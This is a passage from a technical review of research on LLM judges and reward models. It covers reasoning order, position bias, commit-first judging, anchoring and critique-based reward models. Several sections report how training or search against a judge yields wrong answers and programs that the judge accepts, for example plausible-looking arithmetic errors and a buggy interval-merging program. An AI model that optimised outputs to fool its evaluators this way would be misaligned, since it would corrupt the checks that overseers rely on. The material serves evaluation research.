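| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 84.0 | 87.4 → 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 → 72.2 | 72.7 → 79.3 |
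| Mistral 7B | 60.4 → 62.7 | 63.8 → 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 → 66.0 | 64.6 → 75.2 |

Removing the reasoning improved accuracy by 6.5 points on average when the researchers used the mean score, but by only 1.4 when they used the most likely score. This is because a judge's probabilities are more concentrated after it has written an explanation. GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. When nearly all the probability is on one score, the mean is almost the same as the most likely score, so using the mean makes little difference.

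The probabilities bunch together because each run contains only one of the many rationales the judge might have written. If the judge writes that the story is vivid, the score distribution then covers the scores that suit a vivid story. The judge might equally have written that the story was full of clichés, but the distribution doesn't reflect the scores it would have given in that case. Wang and colleagues describe this as the judge committing to one instance of a reasoning trace.

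In principle, sampling many rationales and averaging their scores would restore the lost variety. Wang and colleagues used a single rationale each time and note that they did not try averaging many runs. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 replies and found that analysing first did about as well as rating first, or better. The difference in sampling may partly explain this result, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

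Wang and colleagues also had the judges score both responses in one prompt. Across both scoring methods, judges using mean scores did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. They did better even in RewardBench's Reasoning category, where Llama's accuracy when scoring responses separately was 70.2% with an explanation and 81.9% without one.

The result reversed in pairwise ranking, where the judge names the better response without scoring either. Here, reasoning usually improved accuracy. The figures are again accuracy in percent, using means.

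| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 → 90.5 | 87.3 → 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 → 68.6 | 80.0 → 76.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.9 → 59.1 | 73.5 → 65.5 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 69.7 → 48.8 | 75.4 → 33.4 |

Only GPT-4o on RewardBench did better without reasoning. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two texts at once is harder for a small model, so the gain from reasoning outweighs the information lost from the distribution. Scoring both responses in one prompt is easier because the two scores act as an intermediate step. In ranking, however, reasoning also made severe position bias more common.

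These results compare judges that reason before scoring with judges that do not reason at all. None of the judges gave a score and then explained it, so the results do not show the effect of order. A judge that explained its score afterward should keep its wide distribution, because the software can read the score probabilities before the judge writes the explanation. However, the request to explain might change those probabilities, as it seems to have done for Chiang and Lee.

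Another problem with adding an explanation afterwards is that it will justify the score the judge wrote and show nothing of the other possible scores. For response B above, the judge would explain a 5 and probably not mention why it gave the lowest score a probability of 0.19. Wang and colleagues suggest generating several explanations, each following a different score, which would at least show readers the alternatives.

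### Thinking judges do better at comparisons

Newer models can reason at much greater length than the brief explanations in that study. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models as judges with their thinking mode on and off. They also used RewardBench, and showed each pair in both orders. The largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters, had these accuracies:

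| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% |

The average gain was 10.5 points, using 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt instead gained 4.5 points and used about eight times as much computation as the plain prompt.

This result conflicts less than it seems to with what Wang and colleagues found on the same test set. The Qwen3 judges saw both responses and picked one, the setting where small judges had previously needed reasoning. Qwen3's developers had also trained it to reason at length. The newer study does not show that thinking helps a judge that scores one response at a time and reports a mean.

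The benefit of thinking had limits even in comparisons. On Safety, a detailed rubric with thinking off reached 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for thinking. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because grading safety means applying a policy, and a checklist works better for that than open-ended reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking on, which is worse than guessing.

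Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent. When the researchers swapped the two responses, its choice stayed the same 91.3% of the time with thinking and 83.4% without. When they had another model pad out the worse response, consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without. There were a few small exceptions. For example, thinking made the judge slightly less consistent on Chat Hard when the prompt attached an identity such as "Human Expert" to a response.

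### Consistency when the explanation is removed

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency in more detail. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had judges compare all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. The six answers came from models of very different ability in an easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in a hard set, which made the differences subtle. One measure was the share of pairs on which the judge did not reverse its verdict when the answers swapped places. Another was the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking without contradictions.

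The judges normally explained before giving a verdict. When the researchers told them to give only the verdict, most became less consistent on both sets. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B's consistency got 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed about the same or improved.

Feng and colleagues interpret this to mean that weaker judges need the explanation and the strongest can do without it. Their own figures make that doubtful for these two models. With explanations, Qwen3-30B, supposedly the weaker judge, was inconsistent on 41.3% of hard pairs, compared with 46.7% for DeepSeek-V3. It was the less consistent of the two only without explanations. Removing explanations may have hurt DeepSeek-V3 less because it was less consistent to begin with.

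A judge can also be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by always picking the longer answer. Feng and colleagues find that judges with more contradictions also make more errors. But this correlation is across thirteen different models, so it does not show that removing the explanation raises one model's error rate by a similar amount.

When the judge first wrote a rubric for the question and then applied it to every pair, the first measure of inconsistency fell by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. Increasing the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B improved consistency only slightly.

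### Judges of answers about images

A rationale also does not ensure that a judge applies the standard it was given. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that take images as well as text. Its standard prompt named one criterion, such as factuality or clarity, and told the judge to write a detailed justification before its verdict. The human annotators' preference between two responses often changed with the criterion.

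The best judge on open-ended tasks, o4-mini, matched the annotators on every criterion for only 32.8% of pairs. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, reached 31.4%. The gap was much wider on problems with a checkable answer, at 53.2% to 41.3%. The models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, but it fits the general pattern that long reasoning helps mainly on mathematical and logical material.

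Xiong and colleagues also tested three models that other teams had trained to reason better about mathematics and charts. When judging reasoning, these models were less sensitive to conflicts between criteria than the model they were trained from, which suggests that training a model to solve problems better does not necessarily make it better at judging others' solutions.

One of their criteria, logical coherence, requires judges and annotators to penalize shortcuts such as giving the final answer first with unsupported or inconsistent reasoning. A judge that overlooks the condition about the reasoning might therefore mark a candidate down just for putting its answer first.

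### Ten tokens instead of 150

The clearest recent case for scoring first is a side remark in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026). Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as a judge to rate hundreds of thousands of short texts 0, 1 or 2 for qualities such as fluency or whether the text mentioned a given concept. They adapted their prompts from an earlier project that asked for an explanation and then a score, but found that the judge agreed better with human annotators when it gave the score first. They could then ignore the explanation, which cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10.

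Macocco and colleagues give no agreement figure for the order they rejected, so the size of the improvement is unknown. For the order they kept, they report a kappa statistic, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.86 for toxicity, 0.78 for the presence of a concept and 0.62 for fluency, but only 0.46 for following the instruction. The human raters were the authors, who did not know which method had produced each text.

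This result is plausible for this kind of task. Checking whether a sentence mentions carrots doesn't require a chain of intermediate steps, so an explanation adds little and could mislead the judge. But omitting the explanation would be a mistake for a judge that has to check a proof.

### How much reasoning current judges need

Judges built on current reasoning models will do some reasoning before they score anyway, so the practical choice is often how much they should do. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten such models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, whether each of 600 answers to difficult exam questions was correct. Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low did not change the judges' accuracy, which averaged 96.5% across all designs, or their leniency, which is the share of a judge's errors that come from accepting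 a wrong answer.

Other choices changed leniency a great deal. Detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Two judges with the same accuracy can thus make opposite kinds of mistake, which a developer would want to know before using either to filter answers.

The finding about effort has a narrow scope. The judges saw the verified answer, so they mostly had to decide whether two answers matched, and even low effort leaves room for some reasoning. The study also treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on it, which happened for 553 of the 600 items. A mistake that nearly all the designs made would therefore count as correct, regardless of their reasoning effort.

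### Forcing a verdict from an undecided judge

First-token readout, which takes the verdict from the first token a judge generates, is the method that needs the least compute. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examines how this method affects measurements of position bias. Researchers usually measure position bias by showing a judge each pair of responses twice, swapping their order the second time, and counting how often the verdict changes to the other response.

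The judges were three Qwen3 models with thinking off, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. One of the two test sets was JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of responses to technical questions that invite step-by-step work, with a label for the better response. The prompt asked for exactly one character, such as X or Y. The researchers obtained each verdict in two ways:

- A forced reading compares the probabilities of X and Y as the first token and takes the larger, even if the judge would have started with some other word.
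- A generated verdict comes from letting the judge write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 on a second attempt, and searching the text for its conclusion.

Villuri and colleagues call a judge compliant on a pair if it would have opened with a verdict character whichever response came first. Llama and Phi nearly always complied. The Qwen3 models did not comply on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs, typically because they would have started working through the question. Pooled across conditions, there were 924 noncompliant pairs. When the responses swapped places, forced verdicts flipped on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% for generated verdicts.

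The first figure is large because the forced verdicts mostly reflected which response came first. If a judge always picks the first position, swapping the responses flips its verdict every time. Forced verdicts flipped on 829 undecided pairs, and on 827 of those the judge had picked the first position both times.

The second figure, 47.5%, doesn't indicate a good judge either, because a judge guessing at random would flip on half of all pairs. Writing out its reasoning stopped the judge from always guessing the same side, but it did not give the judge the answers to these questions.

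This is also why accuracy barely changed. A judge that always picks the first position is right in one order and wrong after the swap, so its accuracy is 50%. On undecided pairs, both kinds of verdict were near chance. Across the full test sets, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten conditions, although the largest difference was 6.7 points. Someone who only wants to rank models may therefore never notice the problem, but an audit that relies on forced readings would greatly overstate the judge's position bias. With Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench, the flip rate was 73.1% with forced readings throughout and 51.1% when the researchers had the judge generate text for the presentations where it was undecided.

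A judge that complied in someone else's test may not comply in a developer's own. Qwen3-8B complied on every pair in LLMBar, a set of short instruction-following comparisons, but on only 50.6% of JudgeBench pairs. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the JudgeBench figure to 67.6%. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting the compliance rate with any figure for position bias, since measuring compliance takes no human labels and only one pass through the model per pair.

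Even in a sample of compliant pairs, judges sometimes opened with one letter and then reasoned their way to the other. Llama never did this, but Qwen3-4B did so in 5.5% of cases and Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4%, despite Phi's compliance rate of 97.1%. A forced reading misses these reversals because they happen after the opening verdict.

The evidence on undecided pairs comes entirely from Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, because the other two judges were almost never undecided and the companies that make the leading models do not provide the necessary probabilities. Villuri and colleagues also found no published position-bias figure that used forced readings, so they are warning of a possible error. The practice is common, though. For example, AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used automatic comparison of chat models, calculates its main win rate from the probabilities of a single token. The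 mean scores that Wang and colleagues recommend need the same check when a judge scores without reasoning, because they are only meaningful if the judge was about to write a score.

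## Judges that commit to their own answer before grading

A commit-first judge settles on its own answer to the task before it uses the candidate, then accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. This order is meant to keep the candidate from influencing the answer it will be compared with. The judges in the previous section read the candidate before writing anything, whether they put the score or the explanation first.

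### Ten mathematics questions

GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics problem that it could solve when asked separately. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, concluded that the answers it was grading had misled it. They tried three ways of judging on ten mathematics questions from MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions for chat assistants. For each method, GPT-4 made 20 judgments, comparing each pair of answers from two much weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

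| What GPT-4 did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Graded with the default prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solved the problem with both answers in view, then graded | 6 of 20 |
| Graded with its own earlier solution as a reference | 3 of 20 |

For the third method, GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate call, without seeing the two answers. The researchers added this step because GPT-4 often made exactly the same mistake as one of the answers when it could see them while solving the problem. If q is the problem, c is the material to be graded, and s is the judge's own solution, the second method draws s from p(s | q, c) and the third draws it from p(s | q).

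The difference between 6 and 3 failures is small, and the 20 judgments cover only ten questions. The copied mistakes are better evidence that seeing the answers affected GPT-4's own solution. Later judges still used the second method. *JudgeBench* (2024) reports that the judge prompt of Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark for chat models, has the model write its own reference answer before analysing both responses.

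### Training a model on its own verdicts

A judge's mistakes matter more when developers train on its verdicts, because training favours whatever the judge accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this with Qwen3 models and the GSM8K word problems. One model played both roles:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model judged each answer without seeing the correct one.
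3. Where it had accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two formed a pair.
4. Training made the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Zhou ran this loop twice and then compared the model's final answers on separate test questions with the dataset's solutions. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to those solutions.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20 (averages of three runs on 1,319 questions). When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the pass rate was not inflated and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's verdicts, not the training method, caused the inflation.

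The newly accepted errors were shorter on average than the earlier ones and cleanly laid out, but the arithmetic was wrong. They did not rely on formatting tricks. The share of wrong answers accepted also rose for judges that had played no part in the training, from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to be unanimous still accepted 55% of wrong answers in the most favourable run and 65% on average.

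Training against that panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Zhou's explanation is that the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so making an answer look more plausible makes all of them more likely to accept it.

### Where the gap comes from

Zhou calls the difference between the pass rate and the true accuracy the judge–truth gap. Write acc for accuracy, FPR for the false-positive rate, and FNR for the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes correct answers at a rate of 1 − FNR and wrong ones at a rate of FPR, so

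pass rate = acc × (1 − FNR) + (1 − acc) × FPR

Subtracting acc from both sides gives

gap = (1 − acc) × FPR − acc × FNR

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the false-negative rate was about 0.036. The pass rate was 0.716, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy was 0.507, which matches 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036. In the run with the least inflation, training raised the false-positive rate to 0.906 and barely changed accuracy or the false-negative rate. That gives a gap of about 0.72, close to the three-run average of 0.735.

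Since the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − acc. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no result could break it while accuracy stays the same, because a pass rate can't be higher than 1. The useful finding is how close training came to it:

| Setting | 1 − accuracy before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.791 | 0.735 |
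| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, chain of thought | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The main result depends on the low accuracy in the first row, because a lenient judge has few wrong answers to accept when the model is usually right. Zhou produced this low accuracy on purpose. The model had its thinking mode off and had to reply in JSON with the keys "final_answer" and "trace". If it filled in the fields in that order, it answered before it reasoned.

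### Why an independent answer limits the damage

Now suppose the judge writes its own final answer s and accepts the candidate's final answer c only if s = c. If c is wrong and the judge accepts it, then s must be wrong too. Hence

P(s = c | c wrong) ≤ P(s wrong | c wrong)

The right-hand side is the judge's error rate on the questions that the candidate got wrong. This step needs only the matching rule. Independence lets us use the error rate the judge has when it works alone. If the judge copies mistakes from the candidate, as GPT-4 did, its error rate may be far higher when it sees the candidate's answer.

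In an invented example, a judge is grading the answer 47 to the question "What is 17 × 6 − 45?" and first solves the problem on its own. It gets the correct answer, 57, in 93% of runs, 47 in 2%, and some other wrong number in 5%. Its error rate is 7%, but it accepts 47 only 2% of the time, because it has to make the same mistake to accept it.

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of Zhou's questions, so as an independent judge it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. These are its results on the wrong answers produced after training:

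| How Qwen3-4B judged | Wrong answers accepted | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the candidate | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Was told to solve the problem first and reject if unsure | 71.9% | 128 |
| Had to write "My answer: …" before comparing, with the candidate in view | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solved the problem without seeing the candidate | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The false-positive rate of 0.719 in the second row is about ten times the limit. Zhou infers that the candidate answer influenced the judge's solution, and calculates that at least 1.2 bits leaked from the candidate answer into the solution. As Zhou acknowledges, this assumes that the judge followed the instruction to solve and compare. A judge that passed most answers without solving the problem would also exceed the limit.

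Zhou credits the commitment alone for the drop from 0.719 to 0.012, since both judges could see the candidate. There are two reasons for caution. About 90 of the 128 answers were wrong, so 0.012 corresponds to a single accepted wrong answer. The comparison may also have changed how much the judge could write before deciding. Zhou's ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens and replied in JSON with the score before the explanation. If the judge in the second row used the same layout, it was told to solve the problem but had nowhere to write the solution before the score. Some of the improvement might then come from reasoning first, which usually helps on arithmetic.

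Zhou's result is also hard to reconcile with that of Zheng and colleagues. Both had a judge write its own solution with the candidate answer in view. Zheng's judge, GPT-4, often copied the candidate's mistake, whereas Zhou's, Qwen3-4B, committed to the correct answer 97% of the time. Perhaps grade-school problems are so easy for Qwen3-4B that a wrong candidate answer doesn't mislead it once it has to write its own. Hiding the candidate answer seems safer on harder questions, and the evidence for doing so comes from the full test set.

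Judges that solved the problem blind also accepted few or no wrong answers in other tests. When Zhou used the blind judge's verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented the inflation, but the trained model did not become more accurate. Zhou also repeated the original loop with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, and the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs. On the outputs of two of those runs, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of wrong answers when it scored the candidate. It accepted 1% or less when it solved the problem blind with its thinking mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens.

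### Programs that never match exactly

The matching rule does not carry over to code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Zhou's commit-first judge for code instead sketched an algorithm before assessing the candidate. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the judge's verdicts determined which program to keep for each problem. Hidden tests then checked whether that program worked.

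Committing first reduced the gap between the 8-billion-parameter judge's pass rate and the tests' pass rate from 0.378 to 0.227. It increased the gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Requiring a complete runnable program instead of a sketch gave similar results. Even the 14-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 0.225 after committing, so using a larger judge did not produce the near-perfect results seen on GSM8K.

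Zhou's evidence comes mostly from small models and easy mathematics, with the trained model's reasoning suppressed. It supports having a judge commit to its own answer before grading when the judge can solve the task and a program can compare the final answers.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) asked whether evaluation software uses this method and what happens when it does. Gozel examined 27 default judge configurations in eight widely used frameworks, including DeepEval, LangChain and OpenAI Evals. Three were for subjective tasks, and none of the other 24 had the judge commit to an answer and then decided the grade by matching.

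Nine of the 24 configurations told the judge to work step by step with the candidate answer already in view. All nine contain the same typing error, which shows that they descend from one prompt. Another thirteen gave the judge a reference answer. Gozel does not count these because the judge still makes a free decision after reading everything together. That is a fair reading of the criterion, but a correct reference can provide much of the benefit of a commitment, as it did for Zheng and colleagues. The count also covers only the defaults, which developers often modify.

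Gozel then ran a search for programs that the evaluator would score highly. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a small Python task, then eight more based on the two with the best scores, and so on for twelve rounds, or 96 programs. Half of each score came from tests visible to the search and half from a Claude Opus 4.8 judge, which was run with DeepEval's G-Eval as the DeepEval documentation recommends. A program counted as wrongly accepted if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. A program that passed all the visible tests needed only 0.6 from the judge to reach 0.8 overall.

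The table shows wrongly accepted programs out of 96 in each of two runs.

| Task | Default judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the winning program wrongly merged intervals that do not touch, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The default judge found the line responsible and correctly described what it did, but gave this as a reason for a perfect score. The commit-first judge recorded a correct solution of its own before it saw any candidate.

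For the duration task, the judge's recorded solution accepted malformed inputs that it should have rejected. In one run, the final programs got the same hidden-test score as that solution, 0.667, while the evaluator gave them 0.99. The other run recovered to 0.958. With the default judge, both runs had recovered completely by the last round, so committing first made the final programs worse as well as raising the count.

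The independence bound offers no protection here. Opus failed all three times Gozel asked it to solve the duration task. If its error rate on the task is close to 1, it may accept almost any share of wrong programs. The judge also solved each task only once per run, so a single mistake affected all 96 verdicts, and the search had twelve rounds to find programs that made the same mistake.

Gozel recommends asking a judge to solve the tasks beforehand, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. This is a sensible check, but the experiment does not show that it predicts the outcome well. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, yet the commit-first judge graded it perfectly in both runs. If Opus's true success rate on that task is one in three, the chance of two correct commitments in a row is one in nine. The success may have been partly luck, and a third run could have turned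 out like the duration task.

A cheaper model was harder to fool. As the default judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted only 4 of 96 programs on the interval task in a single run, and it solved the task itself in all three attempts. A developer therefore needs to know whether a judge can do the particular task, which can't be inferred from its general ability alone.

The study had only four tasks, and on two of them Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start, which left nothing to exploit. Gozel's preset rule for admitting tasks would have excluded all four, but Gozel reports them anyway and calls the rule a design error. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, which gives Gozel a commercial interest in showing that they fail. Others can check the counts using the published programs and hidden tests.

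Larger studies support the idea that a judge's knowledge limits how well it can grade. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that a judge's ability to answer a question strongly affects how well it grades other answers. The paper also corrected some of MT-Bench's reference answers by hand, so giving a judge a reference answer doesn't guarantee accurate grading either.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks and gave each judge its own answer as a reference. This raised the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly by 0.35 on average. Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a developer can choose a judge by how well it answers. It also means that a judge will tend to be wrong on the questions it cannot answer.

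### A previous score in the context

Besides the candidate, a judge may read other information too early, such as a previous score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested the effect of including such a score in the prompt. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision, numbered the attempt and gave a previous score, which was a random number below 4 and so carried no information about the text.

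Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rating fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed.

The size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave a 5 with probability 0.93 when the prompt contained no history. When the history was included, it gave a 4 almost every time, whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. Perhaps the judge lowered its score because the text had already failed, rather than adjusting towards the earlier score. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number shown with it.

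Having the judge reason first did not remove the effect of the history. When GPT-4.1 rated a summary, the history lowered the score by 0.43 points with the normal prompt and by 0.63 when the judge had to analyse each criterion before scoring. With a warning to ignore the history, the score still fell by 0.46.

The same thing happened with labels in a real moderation system. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. For a second group, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers presented a false label as the earlier one. GPT-4.1 switched to the false label on 17 of the 167 messages that it got right without seeing that label. The warning did help here, reducing the switches to 7 of 163. Because the warning's effect varied so much between the two tests,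 leaving the earlier label out of the prompt is more dependable.

### Source labels and locked evidence

Labels that name the author of a text can have a similar effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five open-weight judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to compare pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so neither was much better than the other. The labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older extraction program. The judges compared each pair twice, the second time with the labels swapped.

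They compared an ordinary judge with a structured one, which considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. A third protocol, "proof before preference", separates these steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a score or a verdict.
2. The notes are locked, so the judge cannot revise them.
3. The judge scores each summary from the locked notes alone.
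4. The scores determine the ranking, and the justification has to cite the notes.

| Protocol | Verdicts that changed when the labels were swapped | Ties when the judge saw no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76–85% | about 0% |
| Structured | 76–82% | 71–84% |
| Proof before preference | 5–22% | 82–94% |

The ranges cover the five judges. A tie is usually the right verdict for two paraphrases, and a judge that calls nearly everything a tie has few verdicts left to change after the swap. That may explain part of the improvement, but the structured judge also called many ties and still changed most of its verdicts.

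Reasoning by criterion even increased the bias toward padded summaries, presumably because a structured judge can count padding as completeness. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts for that summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the ordinary judge, 9 to 14 with the structured judge and at most 2 with locked evidence.

Locking the notes prevents the judge from rewriting its evidence to suit a verdict, but the labels stay in the prompt while it takes the notes, so they could still affect which passages it quotes. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how far the result extends. When the judge doesn't need to know the source, evaluators can hide it. *SGHA* (2026), a project on finding research problems with language models, used five judges from different companies and hid which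 method had produced each proposal until the scoring was over.

### The candidate's own reasoning

Deciding whether to show a judge the candidate's chain of thought is harder, because the reasoning may contain real evidence, such as a mistake that the answer alone doesn't reveal, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had judges assess the same answers with and without the reasoning. The judges gave their verdicts immediately, with no reasoning of their own.

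The table shows the false-positive rate on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, calculated from the published figures. The rate without the candidate's reasoning is to the left of each arrow, and the rate with it is to the right.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
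| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

Claude and DeepSeek used the reasoning of the weaker model, Qwen3-8B, to find errors, but Claude also became too strict, and its rejections of correct answers rose from 9% to 44%. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, all four judges accepted far more wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks well structured even when its answer is wrong. Whether reading the reasoning helps or misleads a judge may therefore depend on which model wrote it.

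On GSM8K, showing the reasoning raised the Qwen3-8B judge's agreement with the true labels from 75.2% to 94.6%. However, a judge that approved every answer would have scored 94%, because 94% of the answers were correct, and the Qwen3-8B judge came close to doing this by accepting 99% of them.

The judges also reacted to text that had no bearing on the answer. The researchers inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into the reasoning and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the facts came at the beginning and to 39.2% when they came at the end.

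Zhou's ordinary judge saw the candidate's trace along with its answer, so the trace may have contributed to the false positives there too. If only the final answer matters, a judge can solve the question before seeing the candidate's answer, then compare the two without reading the trace. If the grade depends on the quality of the reasoning, the judge has to read the trace, but it can still commit to its own answer first. Tu and colleagues did not test whether committing first would protect the judge from persuasive reasoning.

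### Tasks with no answer to commit to

A judge cannot check a poem or a piece of advice by comparing it with its own version, because two good responses may have little in common. But it can still commit to a grading standard before it sees the responses. In a method that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as a baseline, the judge reads only the user's request, works out what a strong response needs to cover and how one might fail, and writes four to seven criteria. Each must be a question that someone could check independently. The judge then sees the two candidates. In tests by Feng and colleagues, writing rubrics first made judges more consistent.

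If the request is for a polite refusal of a wedding invitation, the criteria might include whether the message clearly declines and whether it thanks the hosts. Writing these down first makes it harder for the judge to decide later that a charming anecdote mattered most. But the judge still has to read the message to decide whether it is polite, and the candidate's style can influence that decision, so a rubric provides no guarantee comparable to the independence bound. Zhou leaves committed rubrics to future work.

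Another option is to give the judge a reference response. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that models trained on the verdicts of judges with a reference scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than models trained on the verdicts of judges without one. Both benchmarks use LLM judges, so some of the gain could reflect those judges' preferences. A reference also gives the judge a new anchor, which may lead it to penalise a good response for taking a different approach. For open-ended work, it makes sense to treat the reference as an example of the required quality and keep the criteria separate.

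## Reward models that write a critique before the reward

A scalar reward model is the clearest example of an answer-first grader, because it returns a number without writing anything. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly trained reward models to write a critique before the reward. Writing the critique first helps on tests made of hard comparisons, particularly in mathematics and code. The benefit is much less certain when the rewards are used to train another model, and two large studies from 2026 gave opposing results.

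### One number, learned from pairs

A scalar reward model is usually a language model whose final layer gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y, instead of probabilities for the next token. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the usual training loss, named after Bradley and Terry. For a pair in which y_a is the preferred response, it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

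The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that y_a is the better response. If y_a scores 1.2 and the other response scores 0.2, σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, σ(−1) = 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference, so a score of 1.2 can't be interpreted by itself.

### Two designs from 2024

Critique-out-loud reward models, which Ankner and colleagues proposed in 2024, first write a critique of the response. A numerical head then computes the score from the prompt, the response and the critique.

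Generative verifiers, which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues proposed in the same year, have no numerical head. The model generates a text verdict on whether a solution is correct, and the reward is the probability it assigns to a verdict token such as "Yes". It can generate the verdict immediately or after a chain of thought. Many later models use a simpler version, in which a program extracts the verdict from the text and converts it to a fixed reward.

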